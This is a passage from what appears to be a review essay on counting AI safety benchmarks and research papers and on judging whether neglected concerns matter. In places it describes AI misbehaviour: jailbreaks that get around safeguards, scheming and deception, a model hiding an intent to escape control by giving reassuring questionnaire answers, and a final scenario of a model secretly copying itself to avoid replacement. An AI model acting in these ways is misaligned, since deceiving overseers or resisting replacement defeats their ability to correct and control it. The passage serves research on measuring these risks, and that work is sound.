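In Li and colleagues' study, the first author assigned the targets alone, and three language models then reviewed the assignments. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but they could see the author's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement figure probably overstates how reliable the assignments are, and they don't present the models' review as a substitute for a second person working independently.

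Yu and colleagues cast a wider net, with 210 safety benchmarks, but sorted them by how well people understand the risk instead of by concern. They asked whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, which gives four classes:

- **Known and understood: 170 benchmarks.** These test predefined risks with fixed methods, such as checking for toxic text with a standard set of prompts.
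- **Anticipated but poorly understood: 33.** An example is JADE, which searches for new ways to get past a model's safeguards.
- **Documented but overlooked: 5.** Researchers understand these problems but rarely treat them as safety risks. For example, a model may perform worse on data unlike its training data.
- **Unforeseen: 2.** These use open-ended methods that can turn up behaviour nobody was looking for, such as putting several models together and watching what they do.

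This is good evidence that most benchmarks test for things people already know about. It is less useful for ranking concerns, because the classes partly describe how a test works. A fixed list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) falls in the first class, and a search for new jailbreaks falls in the second, though the concern is the same. The last class was also bound to be small, because a benchmark needs test items and a scoring rule, and both are hard to write for a risk nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact numbers as indicative.

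### Counting papers

Counting papers captures work that never becomes a benchmark. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or none of these. It then reread the likely safety and ethics papers, dropped those in which the topic was only a side note, and assigned each remaining paper to one main subfield.

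That left 2,182 safety papers. Three subfields account for 72% of them: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended (398). Four subfields closely tied to catastrophic risk have only 28 papers in total: scheming and deception (14); dangerous-capability evaluations (11); control, or keeping a model safe even if it works against its overseers (2); and biological risk (1).

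The three big subfields are methods, however, while most of the small ones are concerns. A red-teaming paper might try to get a model to produce insults or instructions for making a pathogen, and its main subfield could be red-teaming in either case. So more than one paper probably bears on biological risk. Many of the 2,182 papers also aren't evaluations. A paper about alignment training, which changes how a model behaves, may include only enough testing to show that the training worked. The count measures research attention, which is related to evaluation effort but not the same.

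Scheming and dangerous capabilities were already familiar topics when most of the safety papers appeared, so the small numbers can't be explained by the topics being new. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and about 85% of the total appeared in the last two years.

The boundary between safety and ethics affects the counts even more than the choice of subfields does. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition of safety found in developers' own policies to show what it leaves out. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, for example. Under that definition, social bias in language models normally counts as ethics, and interpretability is the largest subfield. Combining safety and ethics puts privacy first, with 949 papers, followed by fairness in decisions such as who gets a loan or a job, with 883. Merging the three fairness subfields as well puts fairness first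 by a wide margin, with 1,778 papers.

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep after the first reading (kappa 0.89), but less on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper (kappa 0.46). One author examined 34 of the disagreements about centrality and sided with the original model in 29. That is reassuring, although someone with no stake in the study would have been a better judge. The sizes of the subfields are less certain than the overall growth, because relabeling one paper could double or eliminate a subfield that has only one or two.

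### Why the counts disagree

Prandi and colleagues' corpus has no questions about collusion between AI systems, mainly because most of their benchmarks are general ones that test one model at a time, with no other model to collude with. Li and colleagues looked only at tests of agents and excluded BBQ and similar benchmarks by rule. Bias isn't among their ten risks, so their catalogue doesn't show that it is one of the most heavily tested concerns in AI.

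Timing adds to the difference. Prandi and colleagues' paper is from 2025, and eight of the nine benchmarks on interactions between agents, along with all six on autonomy, appeared in 2025 or later. A concern can go from no benchmarks to several within a year, so the result of a count depends heavily on when it was made.

Different definitions explain a disagreement in the opposite direction. One count includes more than 36,000 questions on unreliable performance, while the other includes no benchmark dedicated to robustness. The first total includes exam questions from MMLU, on the grounds that a model's scores vary between subjects. Li and colleagues meant more specific problems, such as whether an agent behaves differently when someone rewords a request, or whether one early mistake ruins a long task. Seven of their benchmarks touch on such problems, but none is mainly about them.

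Counts of conference papers also leave out work published elsewhere. Only one of the six autonomy benchmarks had passed peer review by early 2026, so a search limited to conference proceedings would have missed at least five. It would also miss most of the tests that developers run on their own models and report in system cards, which include some of the most direct tests of deception and sabotage. If work on one concern appears at conferences and work on another appears mainly in company reports, the second will look neglected no matter how much effort it gets.

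Percentages from different collections are especially easy to misread. Autonomy is a main target of 15% of the agent benchmarks, while scheming and control together make up 0.7% of the safety papers. Li and colleagues began with a much narrower collection, so the difference doesn't show that benchmark makers care twenty times as much about the problem. In a collection the size of Yu and colleagues', the same six benchmarks would make up less than 3%.

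Despite these differences, tests of dangers that come from a model's own aims are scarcer than tests of bias, toxic text or harmful requests, and they are mostly new. The claim that nobody tests for loss of control was already overstated in 2025 and is now wrong. The size of the gap depends so heavily on the counting method that no single figure for it is very reliable.

### Coverage in September 2026

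*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes a more recent public dashboard, launched in September 2026, that uses both of the lists above. Its makers used the MIT repository as a guide to match each benchmark to specific harms, then matched those harms to the Code's four risks. This middle step makes it easier to see why a benchmark was placed under a particular risk, although the makers accept that other experts might match the benchmarks and harms differently.

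They also removed near-identical questions by measuring how similar the questions in each benchmark were and dropping duplicates, and they capped the number from any one source. This left 1,188 items, which they used to test 18 models.

The dashboard's full view has 20 rows of tests, though the paper refers to 19 benchmarks. Harmful manipulation has 11 rows, cyber offence 5, CBRN weapons 3 and loss of control 1. Three of the rows don't count towards a model's grade, including one that checks whether a model wrongly refuses legitimate security questions. Without these three, cyber offence has 3 rows and CBRN weapons 2.

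Manipulation leads partly because its category, too, is broad. One test assigns the model the role of a persuader with an unethical goal and records whether it accepts. Another checks for flattery and attempts to keep users talking. But in others, the model has to rate political leaders, name a country's role models or say whether it would accept limits on human rights. These tests may reveal a model's political leanings, which could influence users, but they don't measure whether it can change anyone's mind.

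Another model reworded the dashboard's items and placed them in realistic scenarios, so that systems couldn't rely on having memorised the originals. A person compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, though only 67% of those on manipulation did. New versions are easy to produce, but some may no longer belong under the same concern as the originals.

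The dashboard includes only the tests that its makers thought gave the clearest evidence on each risk. It has none of the six autonomy benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, so its single row for loss of control doesn't mean that only one test exists. Still, a team that set out to cover all four risks ended up with eleven tests for one risk and one for loss of control. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has also described safety benchmarks for the four risks as still in development.

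The one test of loss of control consists of multiple-choice questions about whether the model would like to gain power or resources or keep itself running, and whether it would join other AIs against the people in charge. The test is quick to run and easy to score, but it relies on the model's own account of what it wants, and a model that intended to escape human control would have good reason to give the reassuring answer.

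## Judging whether a little-studied concern is important

Whether it is reasonable to have eleven rows of tests for harmful manipulation and one for loss of control depends on how much damage each is likely to do. A low count is a sign of neglect only when the concern is important, so anyone calling a concern neglected has to estimate its importance without relying on how much attention it already gets.

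To judge how important a little-studied concern is, one can ask experts, count the harms that have already happened, or work out how often people use AI in ways that could lead to such harms. These methods can produce very different results for the same concern.

### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated the MIT repository's 24 subdomains of risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw each other's ratings and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

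For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Level 1 is negligible. Level 3, "substantial", includes 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4, "severe", includes up to a million. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

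The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, assuming that companies and governments take no new precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
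| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within this top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. A high rating also doesn't mean someone should build a test. For example, "competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states rushing out unsafe systems to beat each other, and nobody can measure that by questioning a model.

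Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. Suppose one risk has a 5% chance of catastrophe (scored 5) and is otherwise negligible (scored 1), so its mean severity is 1.2. A second risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm (scored 3), killing up to 99 people. If the catastrophe would kill more than a million people, the first risk's expected toll is over 50,000 deaths, hundreds of times the second's, yet its mean severity is much lower.

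The chance of catastrophe is more useful for grave concerns, but it varies little among them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 stayed above 5% even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. So they rated the most likely catastrophe at most about four times as likely as the least likely one. Counts of tests and papers vary far more. This looks similar to genes, where attention varies much more than importance. The same caution applies, because the top level has no upper limit, so a million deaths and human extinction count the same.

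The experts may also overestimate the risks in general. The researchers point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned. This could distort the ranking only if some groups exaggerate more than others, which is possible because each risk had its own group of specialists.

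Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI too much, shows how much a risk's ranking can depend on the wording of the question. It came 8th of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by mean severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, or that the severity scale misses something experts care about. The second explanation seems plausible. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and breaches of privacy, but not losing a skill or becoming emotionally dependent, so an expert worried about either had no obvious place to record it.

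### Counting harms that have happened

Incident databases collect reports of AI systems failing or causing harm in the real world. Judging a concern's importance by these reports requires no forecasting, and records of actual losses can show that experts have been focusing on the wrong problems. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, describes how this happened in cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged cryptographic systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and weaknesses in how people worked, rather than from breaking the mathematics.

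But incident records include only harms that someone notices and reports. AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they over-represent harms in English-speaking countries and miss many that affect marginalised or remote groups, as Gaikwad notes.

Harm can also go unreported because no single case looks like an accident. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study that Gaikwad cites found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Hospitals had used the devices for decades by then. A doctor who saw one falsely normal reading had no reason to report it, and the problem became visible only when researchers compared many patients.

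Tests can miss the same problems that incident records miss. Gaikwad gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark, then machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The gap is too large to be chance, although some of it could come from poor translation or from mistakes by the model that judged the replies. If English tests miss these failures and English-language news doesn't cover the people they harm, a low incident count will seem to confirm that there is nothing to test for.

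Incident counts are least useful for catastrophes that have never happened. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% over five years, or roughly 4% a year. At that level of risk, any given year will probably pass without a catastrophe, so one such year is very weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

### Measuring how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose adjusting benchmark scores for how often each problem comes up in real use. They take the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse and multiply it by prevalence, the share of real queries that fall into that category:

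calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the safety benchmark AIR 2024, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real queries. So the calibrated frequency is 0.022 × 0.0005, or 11 per million queries.

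The last two columns of the table give the calibrated frequency per million queries, first as Yu and colleagues published it and then as calculated from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
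| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

The published results for violence and sexual content don't match the formula. Swapping the two prevalences reproduces both results, so someone probably switched the figures, either in the calculation or in the table. Which category comes first depends on where the switch happened. Sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence if the table is right, but violence is nearly ten times as frequent if the table has the prevalences the wrong way round.

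Either way, the example supports Yu and colleagues' main point. The refusal rates are all between 80% and 98%, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of at least several hundred.

Calibrated frequency doesn't measure importance, because it leaves out severity. Self-harm comes last in the table, although one bad reply could contribute to a death, while a lot of sexual content may hurt nobody. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity. Calibrated frequency also depends on refusal rates, which partly reflect earlier safety work. If developers train a model to refuse requests about self-harm, the calibrated frequency of self-harm falls, and the concern can look unimportant because people have worked hard on it. Using prevalence alone avoids most of this second problem.

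Sampling can also miss rare requests. If one query in ten million came from someone capable of building a biological weapon, a sample of a million queries would have only about a 10% chance of including such a query, so the estimated prevalence would probably be zero.

The formula also works only for harms that begin with a harmful request. A model can deceive its overseers without being asked to, and a person can come to rely on AI too much through thousands of innocent requests. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) therefore look at broader usage figures in *Brainrot*. According to a report they cite, which was produced with OpenAI, ChatGPT had 700 million users by mid-2025 and about 70% of its traffic was unrelated to work. Such figures show how many people are exposed to a possible harm, but not how many it affects.

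### Why hard-to-analyse risks stay worrying

People's estimates of a risk may also depend on how easy the risk is to analyse. Suppose someone knows little about several possible catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance. For most of them, a closer look would probably be reassuring. If there's a 90% chance that good evidence would lower the estimate to 1%, there must be a 10% chance that it would raise the estimate to 91%, because otherwise the starting estimate should not have been 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%).

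Now suppose that only half of these risks can be analysed well. The estimates for most of those fall to 1%, and an occasional one rises to 91%. The estimates for the other half stay at 10% because nobody has evidence to change them. If we then rank all the risks by how worrying they seem, most of those near the top will be hard to analyse, even though the hard-to-analyse risks are no more dangerous on average.

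Climate change and misaligned AI are a real example of such a pair. Climate researchers can check their models against data, and they have records of how past temperature changes affected living things. People who study misaligned AI have had to rely much more on analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may differ greatly from later ones. Even if the danger from misaligned AI were small, they would struggle to become confident of that.

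It is reasonable to stay worried in this situation, because a person who can't rule out a disaster should keep giving it some weight. But how much weight depends heavily on their starting estimate, and someone who began at 0.1% instead of 10% would have equally little reason to change theirs. This may be part of why the experts in the Delphi study disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to base an estimate on.

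A concern that is hard to measure may get few tests for that reason, and people may rate it as highly important because they have no test results to reassure them. The lack of tests and the high rating would both make it look neglected. If a study found that hard-to-measure concerns were the most neglected, the finding could partly reflect how people form their ratings.

Ratings may also be biased in the other direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster becoming catastrophic than a gradual social change doing so, which would lower their ratings of slow, diffuse harms. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so importance ratings are least reliable for the concerns whose neglect is most disputed.

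### Disagreements about what counts as safety

People sometimes disagree about whether a concern is important because they disagree about which harms AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares a broad definition of the field, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, with a narrow one, which covers mainly or only catastrophes from future systems.

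Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow definition of safety excludes racial harm. None of the 2,182 safety papers they found names Black communities. Because their own definitions classified most research on social bias as ethics, they also checked how papers describe racial harm, which doesn't depend on that classification. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. The rest did not, including papers that found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

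There is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but titles and abstracts can't show why. A concern can be left out of "safety" and still be tested, since fairness has more than twice as many papers as the largest safety subfield. The label still matters because developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers would trigger extra safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not racial discrimination, so a bad result on a bias test may not trigger extra safeguards.

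Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar case about deskilling (losing abilities by leaving the work to AI) and addiction. They searched for keywords in developers' documents and in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. It would have missed relevant work that used other terms, but only a large number of missed papers would change the finding that little research addresses these threats.

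Some evidence suggests that deskilling is already happening. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continued exposure to AI assistance. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants learning data science, those with AI did better on the tasks but worse on technical questions about their new skills. The evidence on addiction is weaker. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users linked heavier use to loneliness and emotional dependence, but this may be because lonely people use it more. No one has good data on how common addiction is.

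The main argument for giving catastrophic risks priority is their scale. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". If importance means expected harm, this is a serious argument. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive has an expected toll of about 80 million deaths, far more than any harm AI is known to have done. But someone has to justify the 1%, and for this kind of risk the result depends mostly on the starting estimate.

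Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that, under a broad definition, research on catastrophic risks could still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. They also think the two kinds of harm overlap. For instance, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Judging all research by the harm it prevents is appealing but hard to do when one harm is well documented and the other is speculative.

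Researchers rarely attempt the comparison in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 59 as "critical bridging", which means addressing the fields' disagreements while looking for shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for many of these papers, since a technical paper may have no reason to mention the other field.

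Silva and Oduro's count showed that very few conference papers deal directly with catastrophic risks, though the dispute can make it sound as though these risks already get the attention that other concerns lack. Someone could accept that catastrophes should come first and still think that researchers are neglecting them.

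## Testing whether measurability predicts effort

If ease of measurement explains which AI safety concerns get tested, it should roughly predict which concerns have the most tests. Stoeger and colleagues ran this kind of check for genes by predicting paper counts from gene properties. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety. A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found seven studies near the subject, and none appears to compare ease of measurement with testing effort across concerns. The closest, a review by Yu and colleagues, records what 210 benchmarks test and how, but not whether easier concerns have more benchmarks. The search was narrow and could have missed a relevant study.

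Existing counts could supply the effort side of such a comparison. The missing part is a score for ease.

### Scoring a concern before counting its tests

Raters should score how easy each concern is to measure before counting its benchmarks. A rater who already knows that toxic text has dozens of benchmarks will naturally call it easy to measure, and the score will then agree with the count whether or not measurability predicts effort.

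The table shows scores for three concerns on seven questions, with 1 for yes, ½ for partly and 0 for no. The first three questions are mostly about measurability and the other four about experimental tractability. The scores are illustrative, and another scorer might change several of them by half a point.

| Question | Toxic text | Help with biological weapons | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
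| Does the problem show in one model's output? | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Can a machine score it? | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Is there a known right answer? | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Does the harm follow quickly? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can researchers test it without human participants? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is a realistic test safe to run? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do current models already show it? | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Total out of 7** | **6½** | **2** | **½** |

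Toxic text loses half a point only because people disagree about what is offensive. Anyone can read a model's instructions for making a biological weapon, but without making the weapon, it is much harder to tell whether they would work. Testing whether a model helps beginners also requires beginners to take part. Concentration of power happens between people and institutions over years, so it can't be observed in a single reply.

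These scores rate how measurable the harm itself is, regardless of existing tests. If existing tests counted, a set of multiple-choice questions on virology would make biological weapons look almost as easy to measure as toxic text. The wording of the concern matters just as much. Martorell and colleagues tested whether a model will help a user take power from somebody else. That narrower concern would score about 5½, because the reply shows whether the model helped and a second model can judge it. Scorers should therefore work from a fixed list of concerns.

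The scorer should also answer every question as of a set date, because the answers can change. Deception would have scored 0 or ½ on the last question in 2022, but it would score 1 today. For explaining benchmarks built between 2023 and 2025, the right date is the start of 2023. Some answers also depend on tools that researchers have made, such as models that can judge other models' replies. Unlike the length of a gene, the score is therefore not purely a property of the thing being measured.

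Written definitions help different scorers mean the same thing by "partly". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses them for a related purpose, grading the construct validity of studies as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. It lists what a study needs for the top grade, including a test that can distinguish the behaviour in question from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the scale above, a "yes" for machine scoring might require that machine scores match human scores about as often as different people's scores match each other.

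Two people should then score every concern independently. Ideally neither would know the counts, but anyone who works in AI safety already has a rough idea of them, so measurement specialists from other fields, working from written descriptions, might be better scorers.

Adding up the seven answers weights them equally, which is arbitrary. The gene model learned its weights from data, but a few dozen concerns are too few for that, so the scorer has to set the weights in advance. Equal weights at least leave no room to adjust them to get a desired result. Dropping one question at a time would show whether the result depends on any single question.

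If ease of measurement drives effort, toxic text should have the most tests, biological weapons fewer, and concentration of power almost none. A concern that scores low on measurability but has many tests would need another explanation, such as its importance. It would resemble TERT, a gene that biologists study heavily although it is hard to detect.

### The 2025 expert survey

Existing expert ratings of concerns for ease would save work, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing them. It covers 105 technical sub-areas of AI reliability and security research, in 20 categories. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate the sub-areas they knew, only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science.

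Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each sub-area. The importance statement was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

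The table shows the top five and bottom three of the 76 sub-areas that received enough ratings to rank.

| Rank | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
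| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bottom three belong to the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. ("Implicit bias" there is a tendency of training algorithms to find some solutions rather than others, and has nothing to do with prejudice.)

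The gap between the top and bottom sub-areas is large, but the exact ranks are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top sub-area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the sub-area would have dropped to sixth.

The survey's ranking also leaves out many of the concerns that matter here. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included everything under fairness, privacy and ethics, as well as methods for reducing the concentration of power. Of the three concerns scored above, only weapons made the ranking. The sub-area closest to toxic text, "mitigating harmful outputs", was among those dropped.

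More fundamentally, the survey measures how promising respondents found each approach, not how much work people had already done on it. A score of 20 means that respondents expected good results from more money. O'Brien and colleagues do argue that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance, but their evidence from respondents is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured approaches of this kind, only five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

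"Tractability" also has a different meaning in the survey. Respondents rated the evaluation of deception at 4.25, although deception is a standard example of something hard to measure. A concern may be hard to measure but still a good place to spend $10 million, because so little work exists that researchers could learn a lot from the first few projects. In a crowded field, researchers may have already finished the easy work, so the same $10 million would achieve less.

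Comparing the ratings with research counts could make tractable areas look avoided. Respondents gave tractability ratings of 4.33 to weapons evaluations and 4.25 to control mechanisms for models that can't be trusted, but biological risk and control were among the smallest subfields in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) had 127 papers and a tractability rating of 3.00. Interpretability had the most papers, and its sub-areas had ratings from 3.17 to 4.00.

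This comparison is weak evidence that researchers dislike tractable work, because the categories only roughly match and the paper count leaves out company reports. The ratings may also be high because the areas were neglected, in which case they can't explain the neglect.

Across the survey's 76 sub-areas, the average ratings for importance and tractability have a correlation of about 0.51. Important problems may be easier to make progress on, or people who like a research area may rate it highly on everything. The second explanation seems quite likely, since O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each sub-area, and asked respondents to rate the areas they knew. A study of AI concerns should therefore have different people rate ease and importance.

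### A small test on a table from 2022

An older and much smaller set of ratings does include neglect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave 12 research problems between one and three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

If researchers favour tractable problems, neglectedness should fall as tractability rises. The table groups the 12 problems by tractability, with each one's neglectedness in brackets.

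| Tractability | Problems | Mean neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding models' inner workings (1), moral philosophy by AI (3), cooperation (3) | 2.33 |
| 2 | Resisting adversarial inputs (1), communicating uncertainty (1), detecting anomalies (2), finding hidden "trojan" behaviour (2), honesty (3), aversion to power (3), moral decision-making (3), improving leaders' judgement (3) | 2.25 |
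| 3 | Defending computers against attack (3) | 3.00 |

There is no sign that the tractable problems were less neglected. The first two averages are almost the same, and the third comes from a single problem. The correlation between the two ratings is about 0.12, in the opposite direction from what the ease explanation predicts. But with 12 problems, a correlation weaker than about 0.58 is indistinguishable from zero.

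Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is a clear exception to the idea that easier problems get more attention. Hendrycks and Mazeika put it among the least tractable problems and also among the least neglected. They may have been right about its popularity, given how many interpretability papers followed. People evidently work on hard problems when they find them interesting or important.

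The table can't support much more than that. Its ratings are rough estimates by two authors, who expected them to change. They rated both tractability and neglectedness, so their general view of a problem could have affected both ratings. Seven of the 12 problems share the highest neglectedness rating, which leaves little variation to explain. Finally, tractability here refers to making progress on a problem, and most of these problems are about improving models rather than testing them.

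The ratings are also out of date. A new table would probably look different, but it would have the same weakness if it covered only a dozen problems.

### How little two dozen concerns can show

Suppose somebody scored the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository for ease of testing, counted the tests of each, and found a correlation of 0.64. Stoeger and colleagues found the same correlation for genes, but the match alone would not show that ease matters as much in AI safety as it does in biology.

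A standard way to judge the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose errors follow a bell curve:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of concerns. For a correlation of 0.64, *z* is 0.758, and with 24 concerns the standard error is 0.218. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval for *z* of 0.331 to 1.186. Converting both ends back to correlations gives roughly 0.32 and 0.83.

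Ease of measurement would account for about a tenth of the variation in effort at the low end of the interval and more than two thirds at the high end. The same calculation for 12,948 genes gives an interval of 0.63 to 0.65.

With 24 concerns, any correlation below about 0.40 is indistinguishable from zero at the usual significance threshold. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time, so a null result would not show that ease of measurement has no effect.

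Importance adds to the difficulty, because a study also has to ask whether ease predicts effort among concerns of similar importance. The partial correlation estimates this by removing the part of the relationship that importance could explain:

*r*(ease, effort, holding importance fixed) = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

Here *r*₁ is the correlation of ease with effort, *r*₂ that of importance with effort, and *r*₃ that of ease with importance. Suppose *r*₁ is 0.64, *r*₂ is 0.5, and *r*₃ is 0.51, as it was for the ratings in the expert survey. The partial correlation is then 0.52, with an interval of about 0.13 to 0.77. Ease would still seem to matter, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it matters a great deal or hardly at all.

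A longer list would help, but estimating a correlation of 0.64 to within about 0.1 either way takes nearly 140 concerns. Splitting bias into bias about age, race, religion and so on could bring the list to that length, but these concerns would get almost identical scores for ease, and their tests often come from the same benchmark. Counting them separately would make the interval look narrower without adding much information.

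### When ease decides the method

Comparing tests within each concern may be more productive than comparing concerns with each other, because there are far more tests than concerns. Ease could affect how people test for a concern even if it doesn't affect whether they test for it. For example, a company might decide to study loss of control because it is important, and then pick the easiest test available.

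Research on AI safety leans heavily towards methods that are easy to run. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated metrics, while 1.1% included studies of people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Among ethics papers, 68.5% used automated metrics and 10.5% studied people. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since a paper on the inner workings of a model has little need for human participants. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks mainly report the share of replies that pass or fail. This measure is convenient, but as they point out, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

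Questionnaires are the clearest case. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) think the most common kind of test for what models tend to do describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge an action or say what it would do. For example, one question in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained, as the parents asked.

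A question like this would get nearly full marks on the seven-question scale because it requires a single choice with a known right answer, a machine can mark it, and nobody is in danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum has also presented the argument in a talk called *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

Problems begin when people use the answers to predict what an AI agent will do. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and often gives it a memory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that such a prediction depends on two assumptions: that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

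They illustrate the first assumption with a model that learns it will be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A working agent in the same position might receive messages about lunch, an email announcing a model update, a fire safety policy and a list of files. None of these mentions escape or asks for a moral decision. The agent would have to notice that the update affects it, think of copying itself, and carry out the steps.

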